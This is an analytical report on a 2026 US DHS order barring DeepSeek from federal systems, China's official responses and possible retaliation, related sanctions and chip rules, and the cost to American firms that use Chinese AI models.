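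The broadest charge is that Washington stretches the idea of national security to hold Chinese companies back. This order would be a weak way to do that, because it leaves American businesses and individuals free to use DeepSeek. The charge is stronger where an American company runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, because DHS's published reasons are weakest for that case, but the ministry didn't make that argument.

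The spokesperson demands that the United States "immediately" correct its practice and revoke the restrictions. In the same reply, the spokesperson proposes that the two governments use their AI dialogue to build trust and manage differences.

The spokesperson ends the reply by saying that China will take "all necessary measures" against any action that substantively harms its interests. Earlier in the reply, the spokesperson says the US measure seriously harms the lawful rights of Chinese companies, but never says that it has substantively harmed China's interests. This leaves Beijing free to decide whether the order has caused such harm. It could plausibly decide that the order alone has not, since federal agencies seem to have made almost no use of DeepSeek.

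The spokesperson named no particular measure and set no deadline. A headline in Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026) shows that the ministry had already promised "all necessary measures" in July, over American plans to investigate and possibly sanction Chinese AI companies.

### What Trump and Xi had agreed

The ministry accuses Washington of disregarding an "important consensus" between the two presidents but doesn't say which part of it. The presidents had already met twice in 2026, when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May and when Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September.

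In May, Trump and Xi agreed to build a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". In China's account of the first day's talks, Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries, according to Geopolitechs' *Trump-Xi Summit Day One*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the meeting is mostly about trade. It says China would buy 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year of American farm products, and would address shortages of rare earths. The presidents also set up a Board of Trade, for "non-sensitive goods", and a Board of Investment. The fact sheet does not mention AI or government purchasing. An analysis from Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, nonetheless credits the meeting with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks.

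The September visit produced more on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives Beijing's official list of outcomes, from Iran's nuclear programme to the arrival of two giant pandas at Zoo Atlanta. The trade item endorses the Board of Trade and a reciprocal tariff cut, and extends the results of trade talks in Kuala Lumpur. The cut applies to roughly $30 billion of goods, mostly non-sensitive ones such as farm products and holiday decorations, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

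The seventh item sets up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a China–US AI Dialogue, in which the two governments exchange views on risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which nearly match. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, and promises the next exchange "by" November, where the Chinese text has "in". Fudan University traces the idea to a presidential meeting in San Francisco in November 2023, which led to a first round of talks in Geneva in May 2024.

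None of this limits what either government may refuse to buy. The AI item commits the two sides to hold talks and report incidents to each other. A board for non-sensitive goods is unlikely to settle a dispute over software that DHS regards as a security threat. The Kuala Lumpur talks of October 2025 dealt with tariffs, export controls and port fees.

The closest thing to a commitment is a remark Xi made to Trump at the White House talks on 24 September. According to Xinhua's report of the Chinese account, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (李 and 颜, 2026), Xi said that in AI the two countries should each play to their strengths and not put up defences against each other. Barring a Chinese model from government computers looks very much like putting up a defence. But the report presents Xi's remark as his own view. It has Trump agreeing only that the two countries should keep talking about AI and cooperate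 more, and the remark is not in the list of eight understandings.

Xi also said he wanted a relationship made up mainly of cooperation, with competition kept within limits and differences under control. This standard is so general that Beijing could say almost any American restriction violates it. Neither government's published account supports a claim that Washington broke a specific promise, so the ministry's complaint is best read as one about the spirit of the summits.

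The dates also slightly weaken the claim that the order disregarded the September understandings. Mullin's order is dated 24 July, two months before Xi's visit, so DHS could not have been ignoring those understandings when it drafted the order. But DHS published the order only 24 days after the visit ended, and Beijing could reasonably have taken offence at that.

### The Foreign Ministry's reply and a mistaken headline

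The Foreign Ministry had spoken first. At its regular briefing on 20 October, spokesperson Mao Ning said that China consistently opposes stretching the concept of national security and politicising science, technology and trade, and that it would "resolutely safeguard" its companies' lawful rights. Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026) appeared more than five hours before Xinhua's copy of the Commerce Ministry's text. It does not quote Mao demanding that the United States withdraw the order or mentioning "necessary measures".

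Fortune ran Chan's report on the briefing under a headline in which DeepSeek "fires back" with Mao's words about national security. The article itself attributes the words to Mao and notes that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment. ABC News ran the Associated Press story under a more accurate headline, *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). A reader who saw only Fortune's headline would think the company had adopted the Foreign Ministry's language. This matters because DHS's case depends partly on how close DeepSeek is to the Chinese state.

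### The sanctions of 19 October

On the day DHS made its order public, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities over the theft of trade secrets from Google. DeepSeek was not among them. Prokerala's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) lists the start-up Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, the Beijing venture capital firm MiraclePlus, and three investment entities linked to it.

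The case centres on Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer who founded Zhisuan in 2023. According to trial evidence reported in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network between May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Ding told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money for a stake.

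In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. A judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal. The sanctions don't depend on the outcome of the appeal, because the law behind them covers theft of trade secrets and does not require espionage for a foreign government.

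That law is the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which took effect in January 2023. It requires sanctions on foreigners who engage in significant theft of American trade secrets or benefit from it, which is how an investor can be sanctioned. The State Department first used the law in February 2026, against Sergey Zelenyuk, a Russian national, and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The procurement law behind the DeepSeek order was also first used against a target outside China.

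The sanctions are much harsher for their targets than the DHS order is for DeepSeek, which loses one unimportant customer. According to the Treasury's entry for one of the MiraclePlus funds, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), the sanctions freeze the fund's property under American control, prohibit nearly all transactions with it and restrict loans from American financial institutions. The fund's business partners have until 19 January 2027 to complete certain wind-down transactions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

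The Commerce Ministry responded to the sanctions in a separate statement, which the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn published as *商务部新闻发言人就美以窃取商业秘密为由制裁中国企业答记者问* (2026). The statement calls the sanctions "egregious" and attributes the rise of Chinese AI companies to long investment in basic research. The spokesperson does not discuss Ding's conviction or the trial evidence, and successful basic research elsewhere in the industry has no bearing on whether one engineer copied Google's files.

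Both replies mention necessary measures, on quite different terms.

| | Reply on the DeepSeek order | Reply on the sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Correct the practice "immediately" and revoke the restrictions | Correct the practice "as soon as possible" |
| What would trigger a response | Any action that substantively harms China's interests | Washington's failure to correct the practice |
| Threat | "All necessary measures" | "Necessary measures" |
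| Whose rights the measures would protect | China's own | Chinese companies' |
| Appeal to the Trump–Xi consensus | Yes | No |
| Offer to use the AI dialogue | Yes | No |

China's threat over the sanctions is firmer than its threat over DeepSeek. The spokesperson demanded that the United States lift the sanctions and said that "otherwise" China would respond. China has not committed itself to any response over DeepSeek, however long Washington keeps the order in place.

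Within a day, some news reports had misstated the two replies. People's Daily Online's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), an English report from Xinhua, combines them and drops both conditions, so that China simply "will" take all necessary measures. The opening summary of a Chinese-language Global Times report, carried in Wallstreetcn's *美接连出台措施限制中国人工智能企业*, joins the demand to stop "unreasonable suppression" from the DeepSeek reply to the "otherwise" from the sanctions reply, which makes the threat over DeepSeek sound firmer than it was. China Daily's *China opposes US restrictions on DeepSeek* (2026) covers only the order and keeps the condition about substantive harm. These differences matter for judging later reports that Beijing had repeated its threat.

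### The "taillights" editorial

Global Times, a nationalist newspaper under the Communist Party's People's Daily, went much further than either ministry. Its unsigned editorial, which People's Daily Online reprinted as *Washington issues penalty tickets in vain while staring at DeepSeek’s taillights* (2026), compares American officials to traffic police ticketing a car that has already driven out of sight. An editorial in a party newspaper reflects the mood in Beijing but doesn't commit the government to anything.

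The main argument is that the ban failed because DeepSeek's models kept improving even though the order had existed since 24 July. The dates are right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. An unpublished rule about what American civil servants may buy could hardly have slowed DeepSeek's work in Hangzhou, and DHS did not give slowing DeepSeek as a reason for the order.

The writers cite V4.1-Flash-1017's score of 1,670 on Code Arena's web-development ranking as their evidence of progress. They say this put it first among open models and ahead of two closed American ones, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.7. Even if the score is accurate, one web-development ranking can't support the claim that DeepSeek "outpaced" the top American models in reasoning, coding and other skills. The writers name no OpenAI or Google model in the comparison. The score is also irrelevant to complaints about where users' data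 goes.

The editorial is more convincing when it mocks DHS for relying on words like "may", which is a fair criticism of the malware claim. But it also calls "every charge" speculative, and the location of DeepSeek's servers is not speculative. Its claim that no one has ever found DeepSeek to pose any of the listed risks is also wrong, given the South Korean finding and NowSecure's tests of the iPhone app.

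The editorial also repeats the widely quoted training cost of "roughly $6 million", which it gives for an "R1-class model". DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.6 million for the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, and its 2025 paper in *Nature* put R1's additional training at $294,000. These add up to about $5.9 million, so the editorial's figure is fair for the computing time in those runs. It leaves out earlier research and failed experiments, as DeepSeek said of the V3 figure. The editorial then contrasts it with the "hundreds of millions of dollars in investment" behind OpenAI's models, which compares the cost of DeepSeek's final training runs with the whole cost of OpenAI's models.

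According to the editorial, DeepSeek's openness also subjects its security to "worldwide public scrutiny". Outsiders can test DeepSeek's weights, which they can't do with a closed American model. This is a real advantage, but a smaller one than the editorial suggests, because DeepSeek has not published its training data and no one can find a hidden trigger by reading the weights. The editorial contrasts DeepSeek's openness with American products "caught red-handed" with backdoors, but doesn't name one.

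The piece ends more mildly, calling for the two countries to manage AI risks through dialogue and asking Washington to carry out the presidents' consensus. The Commerce Ministry had made a similar request.

### Whether the ban deprives agencies of cheap AI

Other state media coverage focused on the cost to Americans. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), a Global Times article, cites the telecommunications analyst Ma Jihua, who predicts that the order will substantially raise AI costs for federal agencies and their contractors. It also cites unnamed experts who say government institutions will be the "ultimate victims" because they will lose good AI services at low prices.

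ChinaTechNews noted that no agency had publicly disclosed relying on DeepSeek, so agencies may not have lost a service they were using. The argument that the ban took away a service is stronger for contractors, some of whom may have built tools on DeepSeek without saying so.

Even for them, a large percentage increase could be a small sum. Suppose the Agriculture Department's hypothetical summarising tool reads a billion tokens a month and writes 100 million. At DeepSeek's September off-peak prices for V4.1-Flash, that would cost 1,400 yuan, or about $210. A model ten times as expensive would add about $1,900 a month, probably less than the contractor would spend on testing the replacement. The added cost would be much larger for a company that runs thousands of coding agents. The order names no other Chinese developer, so a contractor that needed a cheap open-weight model could switch to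 one from Alibaba without violating the order.

Zhang cites Intel as a parallel. Intel had asked the Federal Communications Commission for an exception to a ban on foreign-made advanced robotics because it had no proven American substitute and replacing its machines would take years. Its case shows how expensive a restriction can be, but it is a poor comparison with DeepSeek because a contractor can often replace one language model with another by changing a few settings and repeating its tests.

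The article's best figure, from CNBC, is that Chinese models had accounted for more than 30 percent of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter every week since 8 February 2026, and for as much as 46 percent. Developers use OpenRouter to access many models. The figure shows real demand among the companies that use the service, though they may well be keener than most on cheap models. It covers all Chinese developers together and does not measure government use.

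Ma also expects the order to have little effect on the worldwide spread of Chinese models, because anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and run them independently. If he is right, it will be harder for Beijing to argue that the order has substantively harmed China's interests.

Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese Commerce Ministry institute, made a different argument in the Chinese report that Wallstreetcn carries. Zhou says the restrictions take away American users' freedom to choose and may leave companies with riskier tools. This is mistaken for private users, since the order leaves them free to choose DeepSeek. The argument has some merit for agencies. The US Commerce Department's tests of jailbreaks and hijacked agents did not cover every model an official might use instead, so banning DeepSeek does not ensure that the replacement is safe.

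The same report states that the US notice did not specify the security risks, but the order printed with the notice lists them. The newspaper's own editorial quotes that list to ridicule it.

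## China's threat of countermeasures in November

There is no good evidence that China made a new threat over DeepSeek in late November. The report that it again promised "necessary measures" does not match any known Commerce or Foreign Ministry statement about the company after 20 October. The ministries did make threats in November, but over other American measures, mainly a new rule on AI chips.

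### What the ministries said in late November

The Commerce Ministry's weekly briefings fell on 19 and 26 November. On the 26th, spokesperson He Yadong urged Washington to speed up the reciprocal tariff cut on $30 billion of goods, according to National Business Daily (2026), a Chinese financial newspaper. He also noted that the United States had exempted those goods from new tariffs it was proposing over industrial "overcapacity". The newspaper carried only that one answer, so he may also have been asked about DeepSeek.

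The best source for the briefing on 19 November is the English website of the Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM). On 24 November the ministry posted three questions there that appear to come from that briefing, about a US–China trade meeting, China's consumer market and the "Double 11" shopping festival. The site also lists five spokesperson's remarks for November, on subjects from trade talks with Canada to American rules for testing laboratories. None of the titles mentions DeepSeek, but the list is incomplete, because it omits the ministry's 17 November statement on chips.

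According to The Beijing News (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 26 November that China would "continue to take necessary measures" (继续采取必要措施) to defend its legitimate rights. He was answering a question about new American tariffs on a number of countries, and he also called overcapacity a false issue.

Someone may have attached that phrase to DeepSeek by mistake, especially since Guo had said almost the same thing about AI chips nine days earlier. A late-November article could also have repeated the October threat without its date. Neither explanation is confirmed, so the supposed November threat over DeepSeek is best left out of any account of what Beijing has promised to do.

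| Date and speaker | Subject | What China would take | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October, Commerce Ministry | DeepSeek order | 一切必要措施, "all necessary measures" | Any action that substantively harms China's interests |
| 17 November, Commerce Ministry | Chip rule | 反制措施, "countermeasures" | The United States "insists on going its own way" |
| 17 November, Guo Jiakun, Foreign Ministry | Chip rule | 必要措施, "necessary measures" | None |
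| 26 November, Guo Jiakun, Foreign Ministry | Tariffs | 必要措施, "necessary measures" | None |

### The chip rule of 16 November

American export controls keep Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China, but Chinese companies had found a legal way to use them abroad. An engineer in Hangzhou could rent time on a server in Malaysia, train a model there and download the weights. The older controls did not apply because no chip entered China.

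The US Commerce Department moved to close this route on 16 November. Its rule gives overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China 90 days to get an American export licence or face further restrictions. Officials will judge each application separately. *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, describes these terms and names Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil as the places affected. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

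This could do Chinese AI companies far more damage than the DeepSeek order, because it threatens some of the computing power they use to train their models, while the order took away only a minor customer.

The Commerce Ministry replied on the evening of 17 November. The Chinese text, which National Business Daily published as *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问* (2026), repeats much of the October statement on DeepSeek. The ministry again expresses strong dissatisfaction and accuses Washington of stretching the idea of national security and departing from the two presidents' consensus. The statement does not mention DeepSeek, though a complaint about American treatment of Chinese AI companies would have been a natural place to raise the ban.

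The November threat is more definite than the ministry's position in October, when it tied its response to the vaguer condition of substantive harm. China "will take countermeasures" if the United States "insists on going its own way", according to the English version in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Washington can meet that condition simply by leaving the rule in place.

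"Countermeasures" (反制措施) is also a narrower term than "necessary measures", which could mean anything from sanctions to another diplomatic complaint. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law uses "countermeasures" for the penalties the state may impose on foreigners. The ministry also used stronger language about what the measures would protect. In October it had spoken of China's legitimate and lawful rights, and in November it spoke of China's "sovereignty, security and development interests".

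The ministry's demands, however, softened. In October it told Washington to revoke the restrictions on DeepSeek immediately. In November it only "hoped" that the United States would return to settling differences through consultation, and it did not explicitly ask Washington to withdraw the chip rule. That left room for a negotiated licensing arrangement, and the 90-day period gave both sides until about mid-February to reach one.

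This wording does not reliably predict what Beijing will do. Chinese ministries use stock phrases, and the Foreign Ministry promised the weaker "necessary measures" over the same chip rule on the same day. If the wording does indicate Beijing's intentions, Beijing was more prepared to act over chips than over DeepSeek.

Guo also accused Washington of "long-arm jurisdiction", that is, applying American law outside American territory. The charge has some merit when applied to a rule that governs what a data centre in Malaysia may do for a Chinese customer, but it would be much weaker if applied to the DHS order, which governs what runs on the US government's own computers.

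### The Shenzhen summit and the AI dialogue

The timing of the chip rule was awkward for both governments. Leaders from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) were due to meet in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, and Trump left for the meeting on the 17th. The United States announced the rule two days before the summit opened, and the rule took effect on the final day.

AI had already caused friction that week. The United States and nine other countries had signed a declaration on AI, and on 16 November a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether the declaration would affect the coming meeting between Trump and Xi. Spokesperson Mao Ning said countries should not divide AI along ideological lines or form closed circles, according to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news service. On the meeting, Mao said only that the two sides were in communication.

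It is unclear what, if anything, the presidents agreed on AI in Shenzhen, or whether Xi raised the DeepSeek ban. More is publicly known about trade. The Board of Trade that the two governments set up earlier in the year held its first meeting, which MOFCOM announced on 20 November. A reporter questioning the ministry also referred to "further high-level exchanges" that week.

The separate AI dialogue was due by the end of November under the September understandings. The agenda probably included the system for reporting AI incidents, which began as an American proposal, according to a photo caption with Chan's October report. There is no public confirmation that the dialogue took place on schedule or produced a result. It was the obvious place for China to raise DeepSeek, since the Commerce Ministry had proposed in October to use it. Diplomats could have done so without either government announcing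 it.

### China's means of retaliation

Beijing would have several legal tools if it decided to respond. Most target companies, so they are an imperfect answer to a US government department's decision about its own purchases.

Since 2020, the Commerce Ministry has had rules for an unreliable entity list, which allow it to bar listed foreign companies from trading with China or investing there. It added American companies on 4 March and 4 April 2025, during that spring's tariff dispute. It then eased the measures from 10 November 2025 to carry out an agreement the two governments had reached in Kuala Lumpur, according to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre (2025). The ministry can therefore impose a listing during a dispute and lift it later as part of a deal.

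The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 allows the Chinese government to sanction individuals and companies that had some part in a "discriminatory restrictive measure" against Chinese citizens or organisations. The government can refuse them visas, freeze their property in China and forbid people in China to do business with them. In October, the Commerce Ministry used the law's Chinese term for such a measure, 歧视性限制措施, to describe the DeepSeek ban.

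China used this law in October 2025 against five American subsidiaries of Hanwha Ocean, a South Korean shipbuilder. It accused them of helping a US investigation into Chinese shipping and shipbuilding. In November 2025 the ministry suspended the measures for a year, according to the Shenzhen centre's next bulletin. By the same reasoning, Beijing could in theory sanction Secretary Mullin, who issued the DeepSeek order, or NowSecure, whose tests of the iPhone app the order cites. Sanctions on Mullin would probably be symbolic unless he has property or business in China. There is no sign that Beijing is considering either step.

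Of China's possible countermeasures, a security review would most closely resemble the American ban. In 2023 China's internet regulator reviewed products from Micron, an American maker of memory chips, and said they posed serious cybersecurity risks. It told operators of critical infrastructure, such as telecommunications and transport networks, to stop buying them. The regulator published little evidence for its finding, and Beijing's supporters now accuse DHS of doing the same. A similar review of an American software supplier would let China say it was only applying Washington's own standard.

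China can also withhold goods that American companies need. In October 2025 it announced wider export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, then suspended them the next month as part of the Kuala Lumpur truce. These controls are probably China's strongest means of economic pressure, and using them in response to an order with almost no commercial effect would risk a much larger dispute.

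A more proportionate precedent dates from June 2026, a month before the date on the DHS order. After Washington added Chinese companies to its list of "Chinese military companies", the Commerce Ministry responded on 22 June by putting ten American entities on its export control list. China also responded with unspecified "relevant measures" against 46 American companies in government procurement, according to a briefing transcript from MOFCOM (2026).

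China could do the same over DeepSeek with little legal difficulty. But OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so banning those models from Chinese government offices would cost the companies almost nothing. To hurt American companies financially, China would have to restrict some other American product that its agencies still buy, and that response would resemble the DeepSeek ban less closely.

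### The draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October, three days before DHS made its order public, China's Commerce and Science Ministries proposed banning or restricting exports of 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power. The date and total come from a Wallstreetcn headline. Global Times reported that 23 of the technologies involve AI.

The ministries would add them to an existing catalogue. Companies may not export technologies it lists as "prohibited", and they need a licence to export those it lists as "restricted". The catalogue covers know-how as well as goods. In August 2020 China added technology for personalised recommendations. This gave Beijing a say over any sale of TikTok's American business, because the app's recommendation system came from its Chinese owner.

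The draft looks much more like a general policy on keeping valuable technology in China than retaliation for the ban, although it and the news of the ban came close together. It covers three industries, and retaliation would be a strange reason to propose controls on biomedicine and solar power. The ministries would presumably also have needed more than a few days to prepare it. The dates rule out a response to the public announcement. They don't completely rule out a response to the order itself, because DeepSeek should have learned of the proposed restrictions by late June and could have told Chinese officials.

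The Commerce Ministry said the AI controls were meant to ensure safety and encourage open-source development and sharing. If the final rules follow that description, DeepSeek could probably go on publishing its weights. A strict version could instead require Chinese companies to get a licence before putting advanced models on foreign sites such as Hugging Face. The outcome would depend on the wording of the 23 entries and on how the rules treat weights that anyone can download. Copies already outside China would remain usable either way.

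Even if Beijing had not written the draft controls with DeepSeek in mind, it could still use them as a bargaining tool, making the final version stricter or delaying it depending on how talks with Washington went.

### What China had done by early December

As of 5 December 2026, China had taken no publicly known action in response to the DeepSeek order beyond its October statements. It had also announced no countermeasures over the chip rule, although the rule was in force and so, on a literal reading, the United States had gone "its own way".

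On 13 November the Commerce Ministry commented on "adjustment measures" to its unreliable entity list, but nothing connects these to DeepSeek. The term could mean adding companies to the list or relaxing restrictions on those already there. The date suggests a link with the trade truce, since it fell three days after the first anniversary of the 2025 changes to the list. The comment came before the chip rule, so it can't have been a response to that.

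Beijing had good reason not to retaliate. On 26 November He Yadong said that the two countries' trade teams were in close contact about extending the Kuala Lumpur arrangements, and that an extension would give companies on both sides a more stable and predictable environment. China also wanted Washington to finish the tariff cut. Retaliating over the DeepSeek ban would have put those talks at risk to protect a federal market in which DeepSeek had little presence.

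## The effect on American companies that use Chinese models

The DHS order requires nothing of companies without federal contracts, as The Korea Times noted when the order came out. Any effect on these companies must come from their own decisions or those of their customers, hosting providers and investors.

On OpenRouter, the best-known public source of usage data, the share of tokens handled by DeepSeek's leading models rose from about 24 percent in early October to 38 percent in late November. Those figures cover customers in every country, so American companies could have reduced their use of DeepSeek even as its overall share grew.

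### Reliance on Chinese models before the ban

Chinese models handled 4.5 percent of companies' tokens on OpenRouter in the first half of 2025, according to Park (2026), in *Chinese AI models now capture up to 46%*. By mid-July 2026 they handled a record 58 percent of American firms' tokens, Fortune (2026) reported. DeepSeek's share of OpenRouter rose from about 9 percent in January to 18 percent in June, according to *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology* (2026) in Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine.

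These numbers cover only OpenRouter and, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), leave out model makers' own programming interfaces, cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run themselves. They exclude, for example, a bank that buys Claude directly from Anthropic or a manufacturer that runs DeepSeek's weights in its own data centre.

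Token counts are also a poor guide to how many people or companies use a model, because AI agents reread their instructions, files and earlier work at every step. In October the average agent request on OpenRouter carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026). A single start-up with busy agents can therefore use more tokens than thousands of people typing questions.

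Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, handled 78 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 23 November, but closed models still took nearly three-quarters of spending. Writing software is the largest category of spending. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took 22 percent of that category and the leading Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, took 10.1 percent, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026), an article on the Chinese state site China.org.cn. Developers seem to use Chinese models for a great deal of low-cost work while still paying American companies for much of the expensive work.

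Ramp, which manages corporate spending for more than 50,000 American businesses, named DeepSeek one of its fastest-growing software vendors in June, Beijing Review reports. Ramp can see companies' payments to DeepSeek, which OpenRouter can't, but it can't see free downloads of the weights. A high growth rate can also reflect a very small starting base.

Several companies have explained their choice publicly:

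- Lindy, a San Francisco start-up that makes AI assistants for email and scheduling, was spending more on Anthropic's models than on the combined salaries of more than two dozen employees. It moved to DeepSeek's V4, and its chief executive, Flo Crivello, said the cost of running its models fell to a tenth.
- Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, uses Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said this cut its AI spending nearly in half while its token use rose sharply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*.
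- Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, confirmed that the company used Chinese models because they were cheaper, Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) reported in March.

Of these three, only Lindy is known to depend on the company DHS named. The order leaves Coinbase's suppliers alone even inside federal agencies.

### What the price gap is worth

Park reports that this summer DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million input tokens for V4-Flash, while OpenAI charged $5.00 for GPT-5.5. At those prices, a company whose agents read ten billion tokens a month, or about 116,000 requests of the average size OpenRouter recorded, would pay $1,400 a month for input with V4-Flash and $50,000 with GPT-5.5.

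| | DeepSeek V4-Flash | OpenAI GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million input tokens, summer 2026 | $0.14 | $5.00 |
| Monthly bill for ten billion input tokens | $1,400 | $50,000 |
| Yearly bill | $16,800 | $600,000 |

The bill leaves out output tokens, the text that the agents write. These cost more each than input tokens, but they would normally add only a few percent to the bill, because input made up 99 percent of agents' tokens on OpenRouter in October.

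The cost of using DeepSeek had hardly changed by the autumn. At September rates for V4.1-Flash, the bill would be about $1,500 off-peak and about $3,000 at peak hours. The cost of using American models is less certain because OpenAI has released newer models since the summer. Roger Sheng, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told China.org.cn that American developers were also working to reduce token costs.

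Most companies would also find a smaller gap than 36 to 1. That ratio compares one of DeepSeek's small models with a much more capable American one, and a weaker model may need more attempts at the same job. Agents also benefit from caching, in which the provider stores text it has already processed and charges less to read it again. On OpenRouter, an uncached input token costs nearly eight times as much as a cached one, so both bills could be much lower. Justin Summerville of OpenRouter gave a more realistic estimate, that Chinese open models are 60 to 90 percent cheaper, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. That would still save $30,000 to $45,000 on a monthly bill of $50,000.

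Companies that run the weights themselves pay DeepSeek nothing, but they must pay for processors, electricity and maintenance. Tom's Hardware judges that this generally saves money only for organisations with heavy, steady use.

### How a purchasing ban could reach private companies

Federal contractors have the most direct reason to stop using DeepSeek. The contract clause covers only work on the contract, so a software company could sell the Department of Agriculture a version without DeepSeek and keep DeepSeek in the version it sells to supermarkets. But it would then have to build and test two versions and make sure it never shipped the wrong one.

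Whether a second version is worthwhile depends on the size of the AI bill. For the hypothetical Agriculture tool, a model ten times as expensive would add only about $1,900 a month. An engineer's time on a second version would soon cost more than that, so the contractor would probably drop DeepSeek everywhere. A company like Lindy, which says it saves millions, would have good reason to keep two versions or do without federal customers. The ban is therefore likely to displace DeepSeek mostly where it was saving little money.

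**Customers' security questionnaires** could extend the ban's effects beyond federal contracting. Large companies routinely ask software suppliers where data goes and which subcontractors handle it. A bank's lawyers might see the order and add a question about suppliers that the government has excluded, even if the bank has no federal contracts. A vendor that runs DeepSeek's weights in Virginia could truthfully answer that it sends nothing to China. It might still change models to avoid explaining this to every customer's security team, particularly as DHS did not distinguish between US-hosted models and services that send data to China when it set the rules for federal agencies.

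**Cloud hosts** matter because many companies can't easily run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters themselves. If Amazon or Microsoft withdrew DeepSeek from its catalogue, those customers would lose their simplest way of using it without sending data to China. A host might withdraw the model to protect its federal business, but it could also just disable it for federal accounts. OpenRouter, an American intermediary, still carried DeepSeek's models in late November, and its two most used models were both DeepSeek's. But OpenRouter is only one company, and it is smaller and has less to lose with the federal government than Amazon or Microsoft.

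Investors could see a start-up's use of DeepSeek as a risk or an advantage. A start-up whose profits depend on a model that the US government distrusts is a riskier investment, and a careful investor would ask how quickly it could switch. But the investor would also notice that the start-up's main running cost had fallen by 90 percent. Since switching models is often easy, it would be sensible for investors to require a tested alternative rather than demand that the start-up abandon DeepSeek at once.

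In The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (24 October 2026), experts said the ban might influence the choices of software firms, cloud providers and other businesses. The article appeared five days after the order became public, too early for many companies to have reviewed their suppliers, so it is evidence of what experts expected, not of what companies did.

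### Fear of a wider ban

The most serious risk for a company like Lindy is that the federal ban is a first step toward wider restrictions. There was good reason to expect this even before October. According to Tom's Hardware, citing an Axios report of 20 July, the Commerce Department had considered putting DeepSeek and other Chinese labs on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to them. Officials had also considered a security advisory discouraging the use of Chinese models, and had drafted an executive order that would have made American companies liable for security breaches involving Chinese models they hosted.

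The administration shelved these ideas after internal objections but revived them in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model. Government sources told Axios that an outright ban might not be needed, because procurement rules, threats to use the Entity List and public pressure might persuade companies to give up Chinese models.

DHS dated its order four days after that report. The order fits the strategy well, and a reader of the report could reasonably see it as part of that strategy. But the recommendation behind the order probably reached DeepSeek by late June, before Kimi K3 came out, so the order may have served the July campaign without having started as part of it.

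Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had separately threatened sanctions on foreign models built with stolen American technology, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*. The September advisory on distillation accused DeepSeek of something very close to building its models that way. Sanctions like those on MiraclePlus could be far worse for American users than the DHS order. Companies that pay DeepSeek for its programming interface would have to stop. It is less clear what would happen to companies that had already downloaded free weights.

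The November chip rule limits Chinese companies' access to computing power but does not restrict which models American companies can use. It also showed that the US government was still willing to add restrictions after the DeepSeek order.

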